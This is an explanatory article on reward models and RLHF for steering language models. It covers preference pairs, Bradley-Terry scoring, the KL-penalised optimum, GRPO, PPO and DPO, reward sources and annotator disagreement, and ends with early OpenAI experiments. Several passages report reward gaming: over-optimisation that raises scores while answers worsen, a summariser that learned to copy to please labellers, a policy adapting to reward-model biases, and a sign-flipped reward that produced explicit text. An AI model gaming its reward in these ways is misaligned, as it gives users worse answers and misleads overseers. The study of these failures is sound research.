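# Reward modelling for steering language models, with open weights and with closed hosted systems

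## Reward models, open weights and hosted access

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores text, usually an answer to a question. Developers train it on comparisons in which people (or sometimes another AI system) have marked the better of two answers to the same question. After training on many of these comparisons, the reward model can score new answers roughly as the markers would. Developers then use the scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to produce high-scoring answers more often.

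That last step changes the language model itself, so an organisation can do it with a model it has downloaded and runs. A customer who queries a model hosted on its owner's machines can do it only if the owner sells some training as a service, which a few owners have done in limited form.

The technique goes back to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of play. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where people chose among four continuations or summaries of a text. It became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) after ChatGPT's release in 2022.

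### Weights and the order of training

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the picked tokens. For any prompt (the text a user supplies), the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and asking the same question twice means drawing from that distribution twice. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy. Steering a language model means shifting probability from unwanted answers to wanted ones.

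The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used had 774 million of them, and large current models have hundreds of billions. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts, but ordinary use doesn't change them.

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text on an enormous scale. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with the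 governor of Florida, a handful of dated news items and some remarks about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a Llama 3.1 model, gives only Bush's name and his dates in office.

Post-training, meaning all training after text prediction, accounts for that difference. It has three main methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between answers, often through a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it learns from scores based on a check that needs no judgement, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs.

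The classic order of post-training stages is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. By Lambert's account, it used roughly 10,000 example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then comparisons on about 100,000 prompts to train a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that reward model on another 100,000 prompts. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million examples and a million comparisons, and finished with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. Developers have since followed the classic order less strictly. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November 2026 talk (Lambert, 2026), describes large-scale reinforcement learning becoming central with DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, and developers in 2026 training many specialist models and then distilling them into one. The talk also reproduces an estimate by the research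 firm SemiAnalysis that, between early 2024 and late 2026, the share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power spent on pre-training fell from 67% to 7%, while the share spent on post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%.

An organisation that downloads a finished open model and trains it with its own reward model is adding one more round of training, usually a very small one, to a model that already reflects the developer's choices.

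### One preference pair

For example, a public advice service might want its assistant to answer briefly, flag uncertainty and pass hard cases to staff. A woman writes that the council claims it overpaid her housing benefit, and she asks whether she has to repay the money. The service has its language model generate two answers.

> **Answer A.** Yes, you have to pay back overpaid housing benefit. The council will usually take it out of your future payments, or send you a bill if your benefit has stopped. It's a good idea to contact them early, have your tenancy agreement and recent bank statements ready, and draw up a monthly budget so you know what you can afford.

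> **Answer B.** Often, but it can depend on who made the mistake, and I can't tell that from your message. One of our advisers can go through the letter with you.

A member of staff marks B as better. The question, the two answers and that mark make up one preference pair.

The mark on this pair does not show whether B was preferred because it is shorter, because it expresses doubt or because it offers an adviser. A reward model trained only on pairs like this one could score every referral highly, even in reply to someone who asks when the office opens on Saturday. So the service also needs pairs in which a plain answer is preferred to a referral, and pairs in which a longer answer is preferred because the short one left out a deadline. The mark is also relative, since, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct in any absolute sense,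 and both may be poor.

Developers may ask staff to compare answers rather than mark each one out of ten because people can find it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores. Ziegler and colleagues saw this in early trials, and found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks.

Developers commonly turn the pairs into a reward model by taking an existing language model and replacing the part that outputs token probabilities with a small new part that outputs a single number, the score. They then train the model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher score. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful, so if B gets 1.7 and A gets −0.4, adding ten to both would leave the comparison unchanged.

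The reward model is separate from the model that writes the answers. It takes in a question and an answer as plain text, so it can score an answer from any source. Without access to anyone else's weights, the advice service could train a reward model on its own staff's choices and use it to score answers from a downloaded model, a closed model reached over the internet, or its own employees.

How a service can use a reward model's scores depends on its access to the language model. Suppose that 80 of every 100 answers the language model gives to the housing question look like A, and 20 look like B. To reverse those proportions by reinforcement learning, the service would repeatedly draw answers from the model, score them, and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Anyone who can send text to a model and read the reply can draw and score answers, but adjusting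 the weights requires write access to them. A customer without that access can still draw several answers and pass on the one with the best score, but the model still produces answers like A at the same rate.

### Three levels of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts models into seven grades of openness, from fully closed to fully open. Three kinds of access matter for steering with a reward model: holding the weights, buying fine-tuning from the provider (the company that owns a closed model and sells access to it), and exchanging text with a model through a website or programming interface.

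| | Holding the weights | Provider's fine-tuning service | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **See** | Weights, internal computations, all token probabilities; usually not the original training data | Answers, and reported scores from the training run | Answers; from some providers, some probabilities |
| **Change** | Weights, by any method, and all the software around the model | Weights, indirectly, with the methods and models on offer | The prompt and a few settings |
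| **Keep** | An exact copy | Own data and scoring rule; the tuned model only while the provider runs it | Own prompts and collected answers |

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define open-weight models fairly strictly. They count a model as open-weight if its developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the whole probability distribution for any input. Most such models still come without their training data and training code, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for them.

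A downloaded version stays fixed, and its developer can't recall it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this mainly as a danger, since people with bad intentions can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can withdraw the copies. For the advice service, it also guarantees that the model it tested in March is the model it runs in November. However, nobody repairs faults for the service, and it must own or rent the machines. It also gives up some capability, since the same report put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones at the start of 2026.

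A customer who receives only text from a hosted system, usually called *black box* access, can't be sure what produced it. The system may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a choice among several models, and Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way of separating the effects of these from those of the language model itself. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses *grey box* for interfaces that also return information such as the probability of the output, which allows some steering from outside. The system can also change while customers are using it. Michaelov and colleagues note that on one test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and that both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available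 model, except where there are safety or compliance concerns.

A fine-tuning service falls between open weights and ordinary hosted access, because it lets customers of closed models use reward-based training without receiving the weights. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes one such service. The customer uploads prompts and defines a grader, a rule that assigns each answer a number. OpenAI's platform then draws several answers per prompt, scores them with the grader and updates the weights. OpenAI chooses which models can be trained this way (the guide lists only o4-mini), and the customer uses the trained model through the same interface as before.

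Customers can keep correspondingly little. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before on 7 May 2026, and its remaining fine-tuning customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4.1 is on 14 January 2027.

### Prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reward models

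The advice service could try easier methods first, such as a prompt telling the model to keep to three sentences, admit doubt and refer hard cases to an adviser. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. It shifts the output probabilities because the model computes them from different text, so the instruction has to be included in every request. Prompting works at every level of access and takes an afternoon. However, somebody has to describe in words what a hard case is, and experienced advisers may recognise one far more easily than they can define it.

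Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights. Staff write good answers to a few thousand real questions, and training raises the probability of those answers one token at a time. Staff can leave the definition of a hard case implicit in the examples. But they have to write every example, and the examples contain only answers to imitate, not replies to avoid, such as confident, rambling ones.

Training on a reward model's scores also changes the weights. The language model produces its own answers, each complete answer gets a score, and training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. Staff only have to choose between answers, which Lambert considers far easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI systems. He also says that the method needs more computing, data and time than supervised fine-tuning, and that the score is only a proxy for what people want,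 so training can raise the score while the answers get worse.

In practice, developers combine these methods. Reward-based training usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, because a model that can't yet keep to a question-and-answer format produces few responses worth asking staff to compare. The finished model still runs with a prompt.

### Kinds of evidence

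Theory can partly answer how much control all this gives an organisation, by showing what a training method favours if people's choices follow certain assumptions. Experiments show what happened to particular models, but they can be circular. Ziegler and colleagues hired the same labelling company to supply the training comparisons and to judge the trained model. They warned that success in such a test shows that the model fits the labellers' judgements, but doesn't show that those judgements capture what matters. Benchmarks measure how often a reward model picks the answer people preferred, which is only indirect evidence of whether training on its scores goes well.

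Case reports from organisations that trained their own models are closest to the advice service's situation, but failures are probably under-represented because these organisations chose to publish. Licences, laws and providers' documents are the best authority on what a customer may do or buy, but only as of their dates. For example, OpenAI will have gone from accepting new fine-tuning customers to refusing new fine-tuning jobs from everyone on its self-serve plan in the space of eight months.

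## The theory: from preference pairs to changed behaviour

Changing a language model's behaviour with preference pairs takes two calculations. A developer first fits scores to the pairs, then shifts the model's answer probabilities towards high-scoring answers. Both calculations rest on short formulas, which predict a good deal about how much control a reward model gives if their assumptions hold.

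### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden positive strength. The probability that B beats A is B's strength divided by the sum of the two, so a team of strength 3 beats a team of strength 1 in three matches out of four. Developers write each strength as the exponential of a score r, because a score can then be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(B)) gives

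> P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

The last expression applies the logistic function σ to the difference between the scores. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as B's lead grows.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the staff's actual marks as probable as possible. For each pair, it tries to reduce the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the staff member's mark. If, partway through training, the reward model scores the advice service's brief, cautious answer B at 1.2 and the confident answer A at 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives B a 0.73 chance of winning. The loss is then 0.31 if the staff member marked B and 1.31 if she marked A. The less probable mark also produces a larger push on the scores, because the push is proportional to the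 probability of the opposite mark, which is 0.73 if she marked A and 0.27 if she marked B.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that two reward models predict the same preferences if their scores differ only by an amount that depends on the question. A score of 2 on the housing question and 1 on a question about opening hours therefore doesn't mean that the housing answer was better. This doesn't matter while training compares answers to the same question, but it would if the service used one cut-off score to decide which answers staff should check. Staff could put the scores on a common scale by comparing answers to different questions, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes is legitimate in theory.

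The size of the gaps a reward model learns depends partly on the annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* represents an annotator's ability as a number that multiplies the true gap in quality before σ is applied. As this number rises from zero to infinity, the annotator goes from choosing at random to always choosing the better answer. With a true gap of 1, an annotator of ability 0.5 picks the better answer 62% of the time and an annotator of ability 3 picks it 95% of the time. The reward model is trained only on these choices, so it learns narrower gaps from careless annotators than from careful ones, even if both groups compared the same answers.

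Pairs also lose information that staff may have had. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, note that two answers rated 1 and 5 get the same label as two answers rated 2 and 3. Meta's developers tried to keep some of this information for Llama 2 by requiring a wider score gap where the preference was stronger. According to Lambert, they dropped this for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished with scale.

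### How far training moves the answers

The second calculation needs two probability distributions. Call the reference model's distribution over answers p₀ and the policy's p. Developers look for the policy that maximises

> average reward of the policy's answers − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the answers y that the policy gives. It is zero when the distributions match, and it grows quickly if the policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gave. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on answers fairly similar to those in its training data, and without a penalty the policy could collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer.

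The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. For one question, the developer wants to maximise the policy's average of r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)). Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

> ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) − r(y)/β = ln( p(y) / [p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The part in square brackets would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1. Call their actual sum Z, and divide by it. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between p and this rescaled distribution, minus ln Z. Since Z doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is smallest (zero) when the two distributions are identical, the optimum is

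> p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

So each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities total 1.

Suppose the service's model can give a third answer, C, which is as brief and cautious as B and also mentions the deadline for challenging the council's decision.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
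| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

With β at 1, B is still more common than C, despite its lower reward, because it was three times as probable as C at the start. Halving β raises C's share of the answers to two thirds. A very large β would leave the model almost unchanged, and a β close to zero would make it give C almost every time.

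Z cancels when comparing any two answers, so training multiplies the odds between them by exp(score gap/β). In the earlier example, 80 of every 100 answers looked like A and 20 like B, and the reward model scored A at −0.4 and B at 1.7. Reversing the proportions means moving the odds of B to A from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, which takes a β of about 0.76 with a score gap of 2.1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a published value of β means little without the spread of the scores. If a service replaces careless annotators with careful ones, that spread may widen and move its model further at the same β.

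Because the formula multiplies, an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability is nearly as bad. An answer that starts at one in a million needs a reward advantage of almost 14 times β to become as likely as an answer that starts near certainty. Reinforcement learning also has to sample an answer before it can reward it. If a downloaded model's training data never included the service's phone number, the model would have to produce it by chance, digit by digit, before the reward model could score it well. Reward-based training is good at making an occasional behaviour common, but supervised fine-tuning, or simply putting the number in the prompt, is a better way to supply missing information like this.

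The formula describes the result of perfect training on the reward model's scores. Lowering β far enough can raise those scores while making the answers worse (over-optimisation), and the formula does not show where this begins.

### One reinforcement learning update

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the optimum by sampling answers. A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

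Suppose the training program draws four answers to the housing question from the current policy, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the answers' advantages, which are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. For each token of each answer, the program computes the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more probable, multiplies it by the answer's advantage and adds up the results. A small step in the combined direction makes the fourth answer more probable and the first less probable. The program then draws new answers, usually to other questions, and repeats the process for thousands of rounds.

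This works because sampling is enough to estimate which change in the weights raises the average reward fastest. The average reward is the sum over all answers of p(y) × r(y). Its gradient, the direction of fastest increase, equals the average over sampled answers of r(y) times the gradient of ln p(y). This formula doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the score can come from a neural network, a person or a ten-line program. Subtracting the mean score keeps the direction right on average and removes a lot of noise. Without this subtraction, all four answers would be pushed upwards, since all four scores are positive.

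GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a good opening sentence in a poor answer becomes less likely along with the rest, and only many further samples correct for that. Because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would have been exactly the same if the four scores had been 0.47, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.55. A question on which the answers barely differ therefore affects the weights as much as one on which they differ a lot, although a question with four identical scores contributes nothing. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division but then puts less weight on hard questions that only one or two samples get right. That may be a real loss for mathematics. For an advice service, small differences between scores could easily be noise in the reward model, and amplifying them seems likely to do more harm than good.

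Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is the older method, and OpenAI used a variant of it for ChatGPT. PPO trains another network, the value model, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come, and compares the result with that prediction rather than with other answers to the same question. Different tokens in one answer can then get different advantages. But the value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory, and *DeepSeekMath* adds that it is hard to train accurately at every token when the reward model scores only the finished answer. GRPO does without a value model by sampling more answers per question, and DeepSeek sampled 64.

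Both methods limit the size of an update by clipping. They divide a token's current probability by its probability when it was sampled. Once this ratio leaves a set range (0.8 to 1.2, for example) in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective. Clipping limits how far the model moves on one batch of answers, while the KL penalty limits its total drift from the reference model. PPO usually subtracts that penalty from the reward token by token, and GRPO adds it as a separate term in the objective. Lambert notes that developers often take only one step per batch, in which case the ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect.

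He also reports that many developers now switch the KL penalty off when they train reasoning models. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, uses a rule to check mathematical answers and has no KL term. This is probably because a check against known answers stays more reliable than a learned score when the policy moves far from its starting point. An organisation training for tone or caution doesn't have such a check, so it has more reason to keep the penalty. It can also retrain the reward model during training. In the iterative version of its method, DeepSeek repeatedly updated the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% older data, because a reward model fitted to early answers may not be good enough for later ones.

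### Training on pairs without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

> r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z

Z is impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a question, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. So Z drops out. Substituting the rest, with the policy in training in place of the optimum, gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a pair in which staff preferred B to A, it is

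> loss = −ln σ( β ln(p(B)/p₀(B)) − β ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) )

The policy's probabilities now replace the reward model, and a developer can train on the pairs directly, without sampling new responses. Before the first step, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio of B's probability to A's rises above its starting value. Training gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

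DPO is much easier to run than PPO, but without fresh samples it can raise the probability of answers that appear in none of the preference pairs. Suppose that, for the three earlier answers with reference probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the service has pairs comparing A with B but none containing C. Training might lead to a policy with probabilities 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, or to one with 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. In both cases B has become twice as probable as A, so with β at 1 both have a loss of 0.22. But the second policy gives C most of the time, without any data on C. C happens to be a good answer here, but the loss would be the same if it were gibberish. Under reinforcement learning, C would turn up in the samples and the reward model would score it. The objective would also include the KL divergence, which is about 1.6 for the second policy and 0.2 for the first.

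Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a general version of this, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data covers every response that any policy might give, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs good coverage only of policies close to the reference model. They also show that a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence.

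In practice, DPO often lowers the probabilities of both answers in a pair, and lowers the rejected one faster. Lambert suggests this as one reason why methods that use fresh samples can do better. Song and colleagues defend the drop in both probabilities when both answers are mediocre, because the model then has to take probability from both to give it to a better answer outside the data. A model that generalises well may do this. As a remedy, they keep the DPO loss for the labelled pairs and add a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. In a test on summarising posts, this method beat plain DPO when GPT-4 judged the summaries, and it kept the model closer to the reference model.

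The lack of sampling has advantages too. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO doesn't depend on where the answers came from, although a falling loss doesn't guarantee a rising average reward. According to Lambert, the developers of both Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their preferred answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. An organisation with few staff to mark answers could do something similar, though DPO would still require access to the weights.

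Online DPO is a compromise in which the current policy writes new pairs and a reward model or judge labels them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that, with large enough batches, each update produces a policy whose samples are more informative for the next update, whereas a method that samples only from the starting model can need vastly more data. The experimental evidence is less clear. *CroCo* (2026) compared ordinary and online DPO for preference tuning across languages. Ordinary DPO rose about 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there, but online DPO, with a separately trained reward model scoring 16 new answers at a time, stayed within 0.2 of it. The paper attributes this to the policy adapting to the reward model's biases. That fits the analysis in *Ultra-DPO* (2026), which concludes that online DPO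 has nearly the same objective as reinforcement learning and inherits the reward model's errors.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which the separate preference model was a key reason why repeated rounds of DPO beat a single round. Training on that model's graded probabilities, without new rounds of sampling, performed about as well as repeated DPO and took about 42% less time. These results suggest that the value of fresh samples depends largely on the quality of the model that scores them. An organisation with a weak reward model may well be better off with ordinary DPO. Lambert recommends DPO as a starting point for most people, while putting reinforcement learning slightly ahead on results. Some methods fall between the two, such as quantile reward policy optimisation, which learns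 from the scores of individual answers.

### Where the score can come from

A **scalar reward model**, the kind described so far, suits qualities such as tone that people recognise more easily than they define. It runs quickly, but it needs many comparisons, and its scores come without explanations, so staff can only guess why a score is strange.

A **generative reward model** writes an assessment before it gives a score or names the better answer. This suits judgements that take several steps, such as working out which benefit rule applies and then checking whether the answer followed it. Staff can read the assessment, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove how the model reached the score. Writing an assessment for each of the many thousands of answers in a training run also takes computing time. In January 2026 Lambert still rated these models somewhat below ordinary reward models on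 tests of picking the preferred answer.

Developers can skip the training and prompt a general language model to act as an **LLM judge**. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers, and the resulting labels train a reward model. A rubric is more specific and lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain. The judge's verdicts on the items add up to a score. For the housing question, the items might be "says that repayment can depend on who made the mistake" and "offers an adviser". This suits an organisation that has clear written policies and hardly any comparisons.

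AI labelling is also cheaper. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI comparison at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Bias is the bigger worry for training, because random errors tend to average out over thousands of pairs, but if a judge consistently favours long answers, or answers in its own style, the trained model will produce them too.

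A **verifiable reward** suits mathematics and code. For the advice service, a program could check that an answer has no more than three sentences or that a date matches a database, but not whether the answer is kind. Even a correct check may reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) discuss process rewards, which score each step of the reasoning, as a partial remedy. But labelling steps by hand is expensive, and it is often unclear what makes an intermediate step correct.

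### Combining several scores

The advice service wants brevity, accuracy and caution, so it will probably need more than one of these. The simplest way to combine them is to put the scores on comparable scales and take a weighted sum. Suppose a client asks when the office opens on Saturday. A plain answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for caution, and a referral to an adviser scores 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, the referral wins by 0.60 to 0.55, which is a poor result for such a simple question. With weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for caution, the plain answer wins by 0.83 to 0.36, but those weights would probably be wrong for the housing question.

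Wang and colleagues make the weights depend on the prompt. They trained a reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network, trained on ordinary preference pairs, takes the prompt as input and outputs non-negative weights that sum to 1. Most of the ratings rose with the length of the answer, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the remaining correlation with verbosity was zero on a reference set of answers.

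On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the preferred answer, this version scored 89.0, while a single-score Bradley-Terry model built on the same Llama model scored 83.6. The two had different training data, so the design may not explain the whole difference. The separate ratings also let staff look up which one was responsible if the service's model starts refusing to say when the office opens.

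### When annotators disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that all the marks come from one scale of quality plus random noise. That rules out circular preferences, such as preferring a brief answer to a thorough one, a thorough answer to a friendly one, and a friendly answer to a brief one. The formula also assumes that the scale is stable, but an adviser may judge differently at the end of a long day or after a change in the rules, and the reward model's input doesn't include when each mark was made.

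Reward models are also usually fitted as if each label were independent evidence. If someone ranks four answers to one question, that produces six pairs, which all depend on the same four answers and the same person's mood. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT team found that treating such pairs as unrelated led to overfitting. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch and divided the weight among them. This deals with repeated prompts, but not with an annotator's habits, which affect her labels on every prompt.

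The most serious objection is that people want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a mark but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, but it is very important that students who need the grant hear about it.

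Suppose that 80% of users slightly prefer other content, by 1 unit each, and that the other 20% value the grant information at 10 units each. On average, mentioning the grant is better by 1.2 units per user. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 points lower (the logarithm of 80/20), and training makes it rarer. The data and the score would be the same if every user were mildly undecided and rejected the grant information four times out of five.

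Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average share of comparisons an answer wins against all the others. This count doesn't reflect how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. As with many voting rules, an annotator who exaggerates may also pull the final model closer to what she wants. Numerical ratings would capture strength of preference, at least in theory, but they bring back the inconsistency that comparisons are meant to avoid.

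*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar score gaps to pairs of answers on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label rather than on a majority vote. Under the formula, an even split corresponds to a gap of zero, so answers on which people are split should get nearly equal scores. Real reward models have to generalise from limited data, and apparently they don't reliably learn which questions are contentious. A language model trained on such scores gets as much reward for taking a firm side in a dispute as for getting an uncontroversial answer right.

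Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by predicting a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that a hidden factor influenced the preferences. They tested this on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The method detected the conflict without being told which annotators had followed which instruction. Lowering the scores of answers with wide distributions also made the reward model much less likely to favour the output of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

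*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that giving each answer its own distribution loses the link between one person's judgements of different answers. Two answers may each have a wide spread, and it matters a great deal whether the same people dislike both or everybody is happy with at least one. Keeping annotators' identities in the data makes it possible to tell these cases apart. It also allows an organisation to train separate reward models for different groups, though each model then has fewer comparisons to learn from.

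*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) recommends stating the context explicitly, for instance by telling the reward model which criterion or point of view to apply. The developer can then choose how to combine the results, whether by Borda count, average benefit or something like a jury. This looks like the most useful approach for an organisation with a defined job. The advice service could score answers separately for a tenant in debt and for a landlord, and decide openly how much weight to give each score. If it pools all the marks instead, the make-up of the marking team determines those weights by default.

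## Experiments on how far a reward model changes behaviour

The formula for the optimal policy predicts that training on a reward model's scores will make occasional kinds of answers common, but will have little effect on how often the model gives answers that it almost never gave before. To test this, researchers need to train copies of one starting model with different rewards and keep everything else the same. Few published experiments, including the early ones, fully meet this standard.

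### Early experiments, 2019 to 2023

Ziegler and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to continue short passages from books in either a happy or a vividly descriptive way. They trained each reward model on 5,000 human choices between continuations. On 1,024 new passages, with three labellers voting on each, the labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference. The researchers also trained GPT-2 for happiness on scores from an existing program that detects positive Amazon reviews. These scores were a poor substitute, because labellers preferred the version trained on human choices in 77% of passages.

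Summaries went less well. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to the posters' own 96% of the time, but they slightly preferred a trivial method that returns the first three sentences to the trained model. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. In the researchers' own check of 30 Reddit summaries, the trained model was accurate on 26 and the original model on 6. The reward changed the model's behaviour a great deal, but mostly towards copying, which the labellers rewarded and the researchers hadn't wanted.

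In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed GPT-2 towards the text that labellers liked least. Reversing the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, but the error also reversed the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. A reward model that recognises unacceptable text well enough to suppress it can evidently also teach a model to produce it. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to halt training, as workers can halt a Toyota assembly line.

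A year later, an overlapping team at OpenAI returned to Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They sent labellers comparisons in large batches, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. Using a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, the team trained a reward model and used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose summaries people preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, with supervised fine-tuning but no reward model, the figure was 43%. Part of the difference came from length, because the reward-trained models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. After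 correcting for length, people still preferred the reward-trained model's summaries at that size to the posters' about 65% of the time.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from a single task to the range of tasks OpenAI's customers requested. About 40 contractors supplied most of the judgements. The team reports using about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model (with four to nine answers ranked for each) and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The last two counts are about a third of the round figures that Lambert gives.

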